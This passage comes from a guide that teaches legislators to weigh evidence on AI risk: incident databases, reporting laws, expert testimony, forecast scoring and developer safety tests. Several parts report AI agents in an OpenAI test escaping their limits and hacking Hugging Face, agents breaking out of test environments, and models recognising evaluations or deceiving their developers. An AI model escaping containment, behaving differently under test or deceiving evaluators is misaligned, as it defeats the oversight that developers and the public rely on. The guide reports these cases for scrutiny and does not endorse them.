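Organisations that want stricter AI laws also lobby, and their papers need the same checks. In December 2023, as negotiators were settling the AI Act, The Future Society, a nonprofit, published *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, which gave the cost of complying with rules for general-purpose models as a percentage of the total investment in building them. This percentage shrinks as an analyst counts more spending as investment. Mueller's 17 percent has the opposite weakness, because it is based on a fairly cheap typical system. Legislators should ask for the cost in euros as well.

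Safety groups can also have financial interests. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools and might have gained customers from such a law. In July 2024, after critics raised the conflict, he announced that he was giving up his stake. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. The foundation's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic. These links do not refute the groups' arguments, but legislators should want to know about them just as they would about Facebook's money.

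In December 2024 CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators, published a study it had commissioned from the consultancy PMP Strategy. The study predicted that generative AI would cost creators in music, film and television €22 billion over five years. Like Mueller's €31 billion, this figure adds several years together and depends on a forecast of a fast-growing market. It also depends on how much AI-made work will replace human work, which nobody knew in 2024.

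Campaigners against the UK government's proposed copyright exception often said the creative industries were worth more than £120 billion a year. The official statistics behind that figure include software and computer services, which make up roughly two-fifths of the total. Some companies in that sector build AI systems and may have wanted the exception.

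## Incident databases and other counts built from public reports

An incident database is a catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, usually compiled from news reports. Legislators tend to get its totals second-hand. When the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the UK government in June 2024 to set up an official reporting system, it cited more than 10,000 AI safety incidents that news outlets had reported since 2014. That count came from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) instead used the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's total is many times larger mainly because the two organisations differ in what they count and how they count it.

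### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor, an AI researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, and a nonprofit he helped found now runs it. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or official report. An editor then decides whether it describes an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to check that there was a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a harm or credible near-harm, and adequate evidence. Editors must also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Editors do not investigate the allegations, which is why so many incident titles contain the word "reportedly".

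A near-harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. An attempted fraud with a cloned voice qualifies if a bank employee steps in before the victim pays. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not qualify, and neither does a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on.

Editors search the existing entries for the event in each new report. If the event is already recorded, they add the new article, lawsuit or regulator's finding to its entry, so heavy coverage of one event does not raise the total.

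Each entry adds one to the total, though the incidents differ greatly in scale. Among the entries added between May and July 2026, one concerns Discord, a chat service whose automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and another concerns a Florida couple whom scammers tried to cheat with an AI-generated image of their missing puppy. Videos of Kosovo's emigrants at airports became two entries, one for videos supporting a politician and one for videos opposing him. A study showing that hiring software rejects thousands of disabled applicants might add no entries, because the editors normally leave out statistical patterns without identifiable events.

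The AI Incident Database had just over 750 incidents in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and its numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. The latest batch of 148 contains a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton noticed fake election videos there and then searched the local press for earlier cases, as he explains in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

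The dates in the batch show how much the annual figures depend on this kind of searching. Of its first 100 entries, 40 are dated before 2026, 32 of them in 2025, so the total for 2025 will keep growing after Stanford's report. Stanford published the figure of 233 for 2024 a year earlier, so its comparison at least uses two totals taken soon after each year ended.

### The OECD's monitor and MIT's tracker

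The OECD tracks AI incidents mostly with software. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 groups a day concern AI. One language model discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article, and the group gets the most common label. Another model writes a summary of the event and compares it with the ten most similar entries to check whether the monitor already includes it.

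A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. In early October 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a combined total of about 18,100 incidents and hazards. One of the hazards was a speech in which Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, warned about superintelligent AI. Another was Apple's plan to warn Mac users about the access they give to AI agents. A legislator who described all 18,100 entries as incidents would be counting Son's speech and Apple's plan as harms.

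Duplicates are more of a problem in the OECD's data than in the AI Incident Database. The OECD adds articles to an entry for four days, and acknowledges that later articles about the same event are likely to become a separate entry. The October list has two entries for what appears to be the same fake video of the Indian actress Janhvi Kapoor, and three for what seems to be one wave of attacks on South Korean banks. The explanation for one of the bank entries mentions only the possibility that the hackers used AI, but the model still classified it as an incident.

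The monitor's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Long-term comparisons are difficult because the OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries, so the British think tank's figure of 10,000 and the October 2026 figure of 18,100 do not belong to one consistent series.

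A tracker from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to sort entries from the AI Incident Database by cause, type and severity. It adds no incidents of its own. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A chart showing that severe incidents are rising therefore depends on a judgement that two informed people often make differently. The best language model matched the reviewers' agreed ratings at least as well as they had matched each other, but the team had revised the model's instructions using the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for others.

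### Why a count can rise

The number of incidents recorded in 2025 was 55 percent higher than in 2024. If use of AI grew faster than that, the rate of incidents fell. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025, so recorded incidents per ChatGPT user fell by about two-fifths. This measure is crude because ChatGPT is only one product, and the victim of a deepfake need not use AI at all. Still, the rise in the count does not establish that AI became more dangerous to use.

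Journalists' interest also affects the count. The OECD reports that incidents have received more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news, but that share could have fallen simply because newspapers printed more about AI companies' finances. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that coverage has grown for some relative to the rest and declined for others. Harms inside private organisations may never reach a journalist. The AI Incident Database's editors also expect to miss more cases in poorer countries and in languages other than English.

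Better detection can raise a count even when nothing new has gone wrong. In a parallel case from software security, Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI, which helps people find flaws that may have existed for years. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent.

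That steady share is less reassuring than it sounds. If it applies to each year's flaws, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the 2026 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 from 2025:

0.014 × 100,000 = 1,400

0.014 × 50,000 = 700

Most of the additional flaws caused no known harm, but the number that attackers used roughly doubled. If AI had found only obscure flaws that attackers ignore, the share of flaws exploited would have fallen. A committee needs both the number and the percentage of exploited flaws, and neither figure includes exploitation that goes unnoticed.

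### Estimating the incidents nobody listed

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it and checking how many fish in a later catch have marks. Researchers can do something similar with two incident lists. Suppose one holds 300 incidents, the other holds 200, and 60 appear on both. The estimated total is

300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000

Of the 200 incidents on the shorter list, 60, or 30 percent, are also on the longer one. If the longer list includes the same share of all incidents, its 300 entries imply a total of about 1,000. The two lists together name 440 different incidents, so about 560 would be missing from both.

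The calculation works only if being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Lists compiled from the news break this condition because a widely reported case will probably appear on both, while a case no journalist heard about will appear on neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If press attention raised the overlap from 60 to 100, the estimate would fall to 600 even though the true number of incidents had not changed.

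Even a perfect calculation from two news-based lists would estimate only the number of incidents that reached the news. If one incident in four is reported, 1,000 reported incidents imply 4,000 in all, but that proportion cannot be worked out from the lists. Comparing a news-based list with court records or companies' complaint files would be more informative.

Poor matching would instead make the estimate too high. If researchers failed to recognise 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the lists described them differently, the estimate would rise to 1,500. They would also have to remove hazards and duplicates from the OECD's list first. MIT's tracker would be useless as a second list because every entry comes from the AI Incident Database, so the overlap would be complete and the estimate of missing incidents would be zero.

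### Layoffs attributed to AI

A widely reported figure on jobs also comes from public announcements. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3 percent of the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or discharge in an ordinary month.

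The 208,000 figure is based on the reasons companies gave. An executive may prefer to tell investors that AI has made staff unnecessary than to admit that sales are weak or that the company hired too many people. Another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. As with incident counts, the number can rise because blaming AI has become fashionable.

It also leaves out jobs that companies never advertised because software could do the work. Goldman sees AI weighing on employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, where the effect could be large without many announced layoffs. The bank separately estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Subtracting 208,000 from 319,000 would not give a valid net gain, because the construction figure compares employment with a predicted trend, while the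 layoff figure is based on what companies said.

### What developers must report by law

Legislators could learn about incidents that never reach the press if companies had to report them. Several laws now require this, but under most of them the reports go to officials and stay confidential.

| Law or bill | Who reports | To whom, and how quickly | What legislators receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | National authority, usually within 15 days | No automatic access |
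| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The model's provider | The Commission's AI Office, without undue delay | No automatic access |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | The office's annual report |
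| AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed in Congress | Developers the Commerce Department designates | Secretary of Commerce, within 7 days | Notice to ten congressional leaders and committee chairs |

The EU defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Providers must report a death within ten days and a serious disruption of infrastructure within two. However, the Digital Omnibus, now in force, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), so regulators will have to wait for most reports about products such as hiring software. The separate reporting duty on providers of the most powerful models has applied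 since August 2025.

California's definition is narrower. A summary in the National Law Review lists theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or loss of control over the model, if either leads to death or injury. The summary also lists harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. An AI system that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone could fall outside all of these. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. The law's author, Scott Wiener, called the omission a mistake.

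SB 53's reporting section, as published by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Officials may pass individual reports to the Legislature, but must first strongly consider trade secrets and security. The yearly summary must be anonymous and aggregated. Few companies build frontier models, so officials may have to remove almost every useful detail to hide which one was involved. A summary listing no incidents could mean that developers had none or that they decided theirs did not meet the definition.

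New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and that reports under it are also exempt from public records law. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Reports could be scattered among state offices. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests sharing them through a platform that financial regulators already use.

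The bill in Congress, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would cover much more than the state laws. Developers would have to report signs that a model was evading oversight or deceiving its evaluators, abilities that could help someone build a weapon or mount a serious cyberattack, and near-misses in which only luck prevented harm. The Commerce Secretary would inform the party leaders in both chambers and six committee chairs, within 48 hours if serious harm was imminent and otherwise within 30 days. The bill would give other members, including the senior opposition members of those committees, no right to this information.

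In return for reporting, developers would receive legal protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company in court, and no government could use one to regulate it, except to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that companies want such protection because an injured person's lawyer would look for a frank written account of the harm. He recommends that governments begin with security incidents, which companies are more used to sharing. A second bill, House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would create a voluntary programme and a national database of AI flaws.

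The UK has no general duty to report AI incidents. Existing rules cover some of them. Manufacturers must report serious incidents with medical devices, and organisations must tell the data protection regulator about many leaks of personal data. Parliament might learn of other AI failures only through the press or a complaint to an MP.

Aviation and medicine have had mandatory reporting for decades. Aviation authorities can calculate an accident rate because they know how many flights took off. Medicines regulators face a problem closer to that in AI. Drug companies must pass on reports of suspected side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration, but the agency warns that these reports cannot be used to determine how often a side effect occurs, because many cases go unreported and the number of people taking the drug is uncertain. It treats the reports as a sign of a possible problem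 and looks for stronger evidence elsewhere. An AI developer usually has a good idea of how many people use its model, but SB 53 does not require incident reports to include that number.

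## Testimony from experts, companies and former insiders

Testimony is what a witness tells a committee in person, usually alongside a written statement. Legislators can interrupt a witness to ask how he knows something, which they cannot do with a survey or an incident count. The answer matters because a witness may mix what he saw with guesses about its cause and predictions of catastrophe.

### Six Senate hearings, 2023 to 2024

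*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held between May 2023 and September 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped statements from 15 hours of testimony into themes. Three ideas recurred among industry witnesses and senators: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with national values.

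Leach puts the number of witnesses at 21 in one place and 16 in another, where ten of the 16 represent industry. The paper's appendix lists 21 people:

| Leach's classification | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Academia and technology industry | 2 |
| Other current or former links to the industry | 3 |
| Academia, without industry links | 4 |
| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
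| Government | 1 |

The industry's share was between 38 percent (8 of 21) and 62 percent (13 of 21), depending on who is counted as industry. The higher figure includes William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, and Helen Toner, a former member of its board, who both came to criticise how AI companies behave. Leach's statement that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" is too strong for either figure.

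The paper finds that qualifications can disappear when senators repeat a claim. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not yet do so. In July the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the qualification.

Leach's other examples are weaker evidence that senators picked up ideas from companies. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA told the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first, four months earlier. Leach also presents Senator Chris Coons as taking up the link between AI and American values from industry witnesses. But Coons spoke at the first hearing, and two of the four witnesses quoted on that theme, including Dally, testified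 only at later ones. The senators and the companies may both have drawn on ideas already common in Washington.

Leach writes from an openly critical position. Leach began the coding from theories about how powerful groups shape what people believe to be in their own interest, and looked for industry framings. The paper does not report how often each theme occurred or whether a second reader would have coded the passages the same way. The quoted statements come from four of the six hearings, and none is from the hearings on journalism or with insiders, where companies faced some of their sharpest critics. Leach also claims that AI models only copy and never learn, which is hard to defend given the models' later results. The paper describes Altman and Blumenthal as unwilling to consider rules that would slow AI or limit the companies' power, yet at the first hearing Altman proposed licensing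 powerful models, and Blumenthal published a licensing framework in September 2023.

Academics' claims need testing too. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned about AI for years, told the second hearing that he had estimated the cash value of human-level AI at no less than $14 quadrillion. Leach notes that Russell did not explain the figure, which is more than 200 times the value of the US stock market.

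Russell had published a similar calculation in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He assumed that AI would let everyone on Earth live at the standard of a fairly prosperous person in a rich country, raising the world's yearly output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion. He then used a 5 percent discount rate, meaning that income a year from now counts for about 5 percent less than income today. For a gain that lasts for ever, the present value is the yearly gain divided by the rate:

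(750 − 76) / 0.05 ≈ 13,500

or $13,500 trillion, which is $13.5 quadrillion. At a 10 percent rate the answer halves. If the gain arrives 20 years from now, the original answer falls to about $5 quadrillion. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that AI would make everyone rich, and Russell's expertise in computer science does not establish that. A senator could have brought this out by asking how he reached the figure.

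### New York, 5 October 2026

All 51 members of the New York City Council met on 5 October to hear evidence on AI and consider ten bills. The hearing lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, a public record compiled by BetaNYC, a civic technology group whose director also testified.

The most prominent witnesses were three former AI researchers. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September, came voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena. Coxon thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI, and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three (Stan, 2026, *At NYC's AI hearing, ex-lab insiders warn humanity may lose control*).

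OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff to the New York City Council's hearing on AI risks. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI sent nobody, despite a subpoena. Graham's job gave him more first-hand knowledge to report than the other companies' witnesses had. Policy staff can state a company's position with authority, but they may know little about what happens in its laboratories.

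Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI did not know, and said it made no difference whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent because none was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*).

Dwyer was right not to invent a number, since nobody has a reliable way to calculate one. The claim that the number doesn't matter is less convincing, because a council choosing between a disclosure rule and a ban would want to know whether the risk was 1 percent or 20. Dwyer also said that companies should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. A legislator can check this by asking whether OpenAI has written such a case for the model it is training now, who reviewed it and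 whether the council may read it.

Jumaane Williams, New York City's elected public advocate, asked the companies which guardrail they would resist most and why. The New York City Public Advocate's *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS* (2026) presents the question as a way to find the level of regulation lawmakers should pursue. A candid answer would show which rule a company finds most burdensome, but a burdensome rule may do nothing for safety. Williams also cited his conversation with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about how far AI might go to preserve itself. This was weak evidence, because a chatbot can write about such behaviour without being disposed to it.

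### The House of Commons, 13 October 2026

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave each side an hour (*AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026). Kokotajlo sat on the first panel with Steven Adler, the AI researcher Aengus Lynch, and Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the government's AI Security Institute. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta followed. The last panel consisted of the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and two senior civil servants.

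This order let MPs put the insiders' claims to the companies straight away. Nobody could do that at the Senate hearing of September 2025 because the chatbot companies stayed away. But the insiders, who spoke first, had no later panel in which to reply. The officials were better placed to judge between the two sides because the institute tests the companies' models. The institute depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation, though, which gives its director a reason to be tactful about them in public.

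The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), published three weeks before the session, listed some of the questions the committee might ask. One was whether the companies accepted mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including signs that human control might be failing. A company's answer puts its position on the record, so MPs can compare it with what the company's lobbyists later request, but it does not show how many incidents the company has had.

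MPs heard one widely reported claim second-hand. According to Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, a former OpenAI researcher told them that an Anthropic employee saw a 5 percent chance of AI plotting against humanity. A committee can check whether the employee said this, but that would not show that the figure is right. MPs would also need to know whether it referred to a current or future model, and what evidence the employee had. If the estimate was based on unpublished tests, the results would be much more useful to MPs than the percentage.

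In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stated as a fact that frontier AI "is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks". The footnote cites answers to five of the inquiry's first 23 questions. Committees number their questions from the start of an inquiry, so these answers almost certainly came from the first panel. The statement may well be true, and the report also mentions incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments. But there is no common scale for comparing AI progress with the ability to manage it, so the statement is a judgement the committee adopted from four critics of current practice. The report would have been clearer if it had attributed it to them.

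### Observation, inference and forecast

A committee gets the most use from testimony by sorting each claim according to how the witness came to believe it. An observation is something the witness saw or did, an inference is a conclusion the witness draws from observations, and a forecast is a belief about what will happen. The table sorts claims that former insiders made in New York and to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

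| Claim | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon: AI writes most of the code at leading companies, and staff no longer check it very carefully | Observation of his own workplaces, inference about the others | Records of code reviews |
| Turner: he sent Google DeepMind's head 25 pages of proposed terms for a Pentagon contract | Observation | His emails |
| Kokotajlo: OpenAI took days to learn that its agents had reached the open internet | Second-hand report | OpenAI's logs |
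| Kokotajlo: companies' ability to spot AI with the wrong goals is getting worse | Inference | Detection rates on the same test over time |
| Kokotajlo: about a 50 percent chance that AI can do the whole research process by the end of 2028 | Forecast | His earlier forecasts, then the outcome |
| Turner: roughly a one in three chance of an AI takeover | Forecast | No direct check in advance |

Kokotajlo claimed that OpenAI was slow to discover an incident in July 2026. According to a letter from a House of Commons committee, AI agents from an internal OpenAI test got past the limits on them and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, so he could not have witnessed the incident. He may well be right about how long the company took to notice, but a committee should get the times from OpenAI.

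A single statement can combine claims about the present with forecasts. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators that AIs now write almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and that about a thousand agents attacked Hugging Face. He also said that automated research would give companies swarms hundreds of times larger and leave people in a position like that of a board of directors. The claims about code and the attack are about the present, and documents could settle them. The rest depends on a forecast that companies will succeed in automating their research. A reader can accept the facts and still reject the forecast. It would also be wrong to dismiss Coxon's account of code review because his view of extinction seems extreme.

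### Money and confidentiality

Company witnesses have an obvious financial interest, since their employers pay them and often give them shares. The Commons committee's Anthropic witness, Lord Booth-Smith, is also a member of the House of Lords and can vote on British legislation. At the May 2023 hearing, Altman told a senator that he had no equity in OpenAI, but he later said he had held a small indirect stake through investment funds. Committees should therefore ask witnesses about direct and indirect holdings, and any they expect to receive.

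Former employees may still own shares in the company they criticise. If strict regulation would lower the value of those shares, a warning from them goes against their financial interest, which makes it more credible. But the shares could rise if a law hurt the company's rivals more. Critics may have professional interests as well. Kokotajlo now runs a research nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, whose influence depends on people taking its forecasts seriously. Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which might gain from a law requiring such standards. Neither interest means that their evidence is wrong.

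Confidentiality agreements can limit what former staff say. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. After the news site Vox reported on these agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back departing employees' vested shares and released most former employees from the promise. Other witnesses may still have promised to protect trade secrets. When they are vague, listeners cannot tell whether an agreement stops them from giving details or they have none to give. A committee can ask whether any agreement limits a witness's answers, and offer to hear the rest in private.

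Legal protection can help witnesses. Parliamentary privilege prevents anyone from suing a witness over evidence given to a UK committee. In the United States, a confidentiality agreement generally does not excuse a person from answering a lawful subpoena, so a willing witness can welcome an order to testify. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* that normally only the majority party can issue a subpoena in the House of Representatives. One of the New York bills would give whistleblowers part of the fines on companies that break the law. This would encourage people to come forward, but it would also give them a financial reason to allege violations, so the council should make sure that investigators verify a claim before anyone is paid.

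### When experts disagree

A legislator who cannot judge a technical argument can still consider whether to trust the expert making it. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed several kinds of evidence that laypeople can use, including an expert's interests, past record and agreement with other experts.

A witness's expertise has to match the claim they are making. Someone who has trained large models knows how those models behaved during training, but may know little about how quickly hospitals will adopt them or whether a draft clause is enforceable.

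Agreement among experts counts for more when they reached their views independently. Suppose a legislator thinks a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, and an expert is three times as likely to warn about a real danger as about a false one. The starting odds are 1 to 9. One warning makes them 3 to 9, or 25 percent. A second, independent warning makes them 9 to 9, or 50 percent. But if the second expert only repeats the first, the odds stay at 3 to 9.

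The same problem arises between legislatures. Kokotajlo testified to the US Senate on 30 September, to New York's council on 5 October and to the Commons on 13 October, so all three heard a warning based on one person's judgement. Legislators can ask witnesses what they base their view on, and whether they would still hold it without a particular study or colleague.

### Scoring past forecasts

A past record is easier to judge when the witness has given probabilities for events that either happened or did not. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. If *p* is the forecast probability, and the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score for one forecast is

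(*p* − *o*)²

The average score over many forecasts runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which means the forecaster was always certain and always wrong. Someone who answers 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

Two witnesses might have given these forecasts for four events:

| Event | Happened? | Witness A | A's score | Witness B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
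| 2 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 3 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 4 | No | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.21 | | 0.16 |

Both witnesses favored the correct outcome on the first three events and the wrong one on the fourth. Witness B has the better score because A was so confident that the fourth event would happen. The scoring rule discourages bluffing because forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe.

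Four events are far too few to judge between A and B. If the fourth had happened, A's average would have been 0.01 and B's 0.11, reversing their order. Scores are also comparable only when people answer the same questions, because some events are much easier to predict than others.

Kokotajlo's forecast for 2028 can be scored because it has a date, whereas no one can score an undated forecast of a takeover until the takeover happens. But a 50 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. A committee would learn more by asking him to predict, for example, what share of research tasks AI will complete without help by the middle of 2027, and recalling him then. He also has an unusually long public record to examine, including a year-by-year prediction of AI progress up to 2026 that he published in 2021.

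### How accurate expert panels have been

The best test so far of expert panels on AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that in 2022 brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. When the institute checked the forecasts that had come due by mid-2025, both groups had underestimated AI progress. The clearest case was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school pupils, where AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance by 2025, and specialists 8.6 percent. The Brier scores for these forecasts would be about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent.

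The institute found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the two groups across all the subjects in the tournament, including climate technology, where participants had expected too much progress. The groups had disagreed widely about the long term, even after months of discussion with rewards for persuading each other. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Accuracy on the short-term questions did not show whose view of extinction to trust, because accurate forecasters were no more or less worried than the rest.

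A 2025 study by the same institute found a similar lag in biology. Most of the specialists it surveyed expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, but a test of OpenAI's o3 suggested it already had. The specialists put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI had such abilities. A committee given only the first estimate would have relied on a figure that assumed less capable AI than already existed.

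Experts have overestimated AI as well as underestimated it. Before METR's first trial with software developers, economists predicted that AI would cut task times by 39 percent, and machine learning specialists predicted 38 percent. AI slowed the developers down instead.

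## Safety tests and findings held by developers

Developers can test what their models do now, while expert witnesses can only estimate what AI will do in future. In a model evaluation, testers give an AI system a set of tasks or situations and score its responses. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether the model can break into a computer network, and others examine behaviour, such as whether it helps with a harmful request. Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, which summarises the results and describes the model's safeguards.

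Legislators increasingly depend on these results because the leading developers have models that the public cannot use. Any researcher can test a chatbot after its release, but a legislator who wants to know how dangerous an unreleased model is has to ask the company or someone the company has given access to it.

A success in an evaluation proves that the model can do the task under the test's conditions. A failure is weaker evidence, because better instructions or extra software might have helped the model succeed. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Suppose that testers hold 300 conversations with a model and see no dangerous answers. If the model gave one in every thousand conversations, the chance of this result would be

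(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

or 74 percent. Yet at ten million conversations a day, the same model would give 10,000 dangerous answers daily.

### Weaknesses of developers' own tests

The developer decides which dangers to test for, how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities, and what score counts as dangerous. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's case for setting up its own testing body, warned that developers' safety research lacked a common standard of quality or consistency. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get access to its most powerful cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI set the threshold itself, so a legislator would need the company's definition before comparing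 Astra with a rival's model.

It is hard to say whether a company's interests lead it to overstate or understate its findings in such an announcement. Holding back part of a product reduces sales, which makes the finding more credible. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may take a warning about a model's power as a sign of its value.

Outsiders often cannot repeat a developer's tests. The model may be unreleased or already replaced, and developers keep some questions secret because publishing them could help someone build a weapon or let later models learn the answers in training. OpenAI and Anthropic partly addressed this in the summer of 2025 by testing each other's publicly available models for problems that the developer's own tests might have missed (Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*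 (2025)). Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated misuse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. The o3 result is the more persuasive of the two because it favoured a competitor.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6.2 (2026) that the Astra version showed more signs of detecting evaluations.

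### The cryptography findings of December 2026

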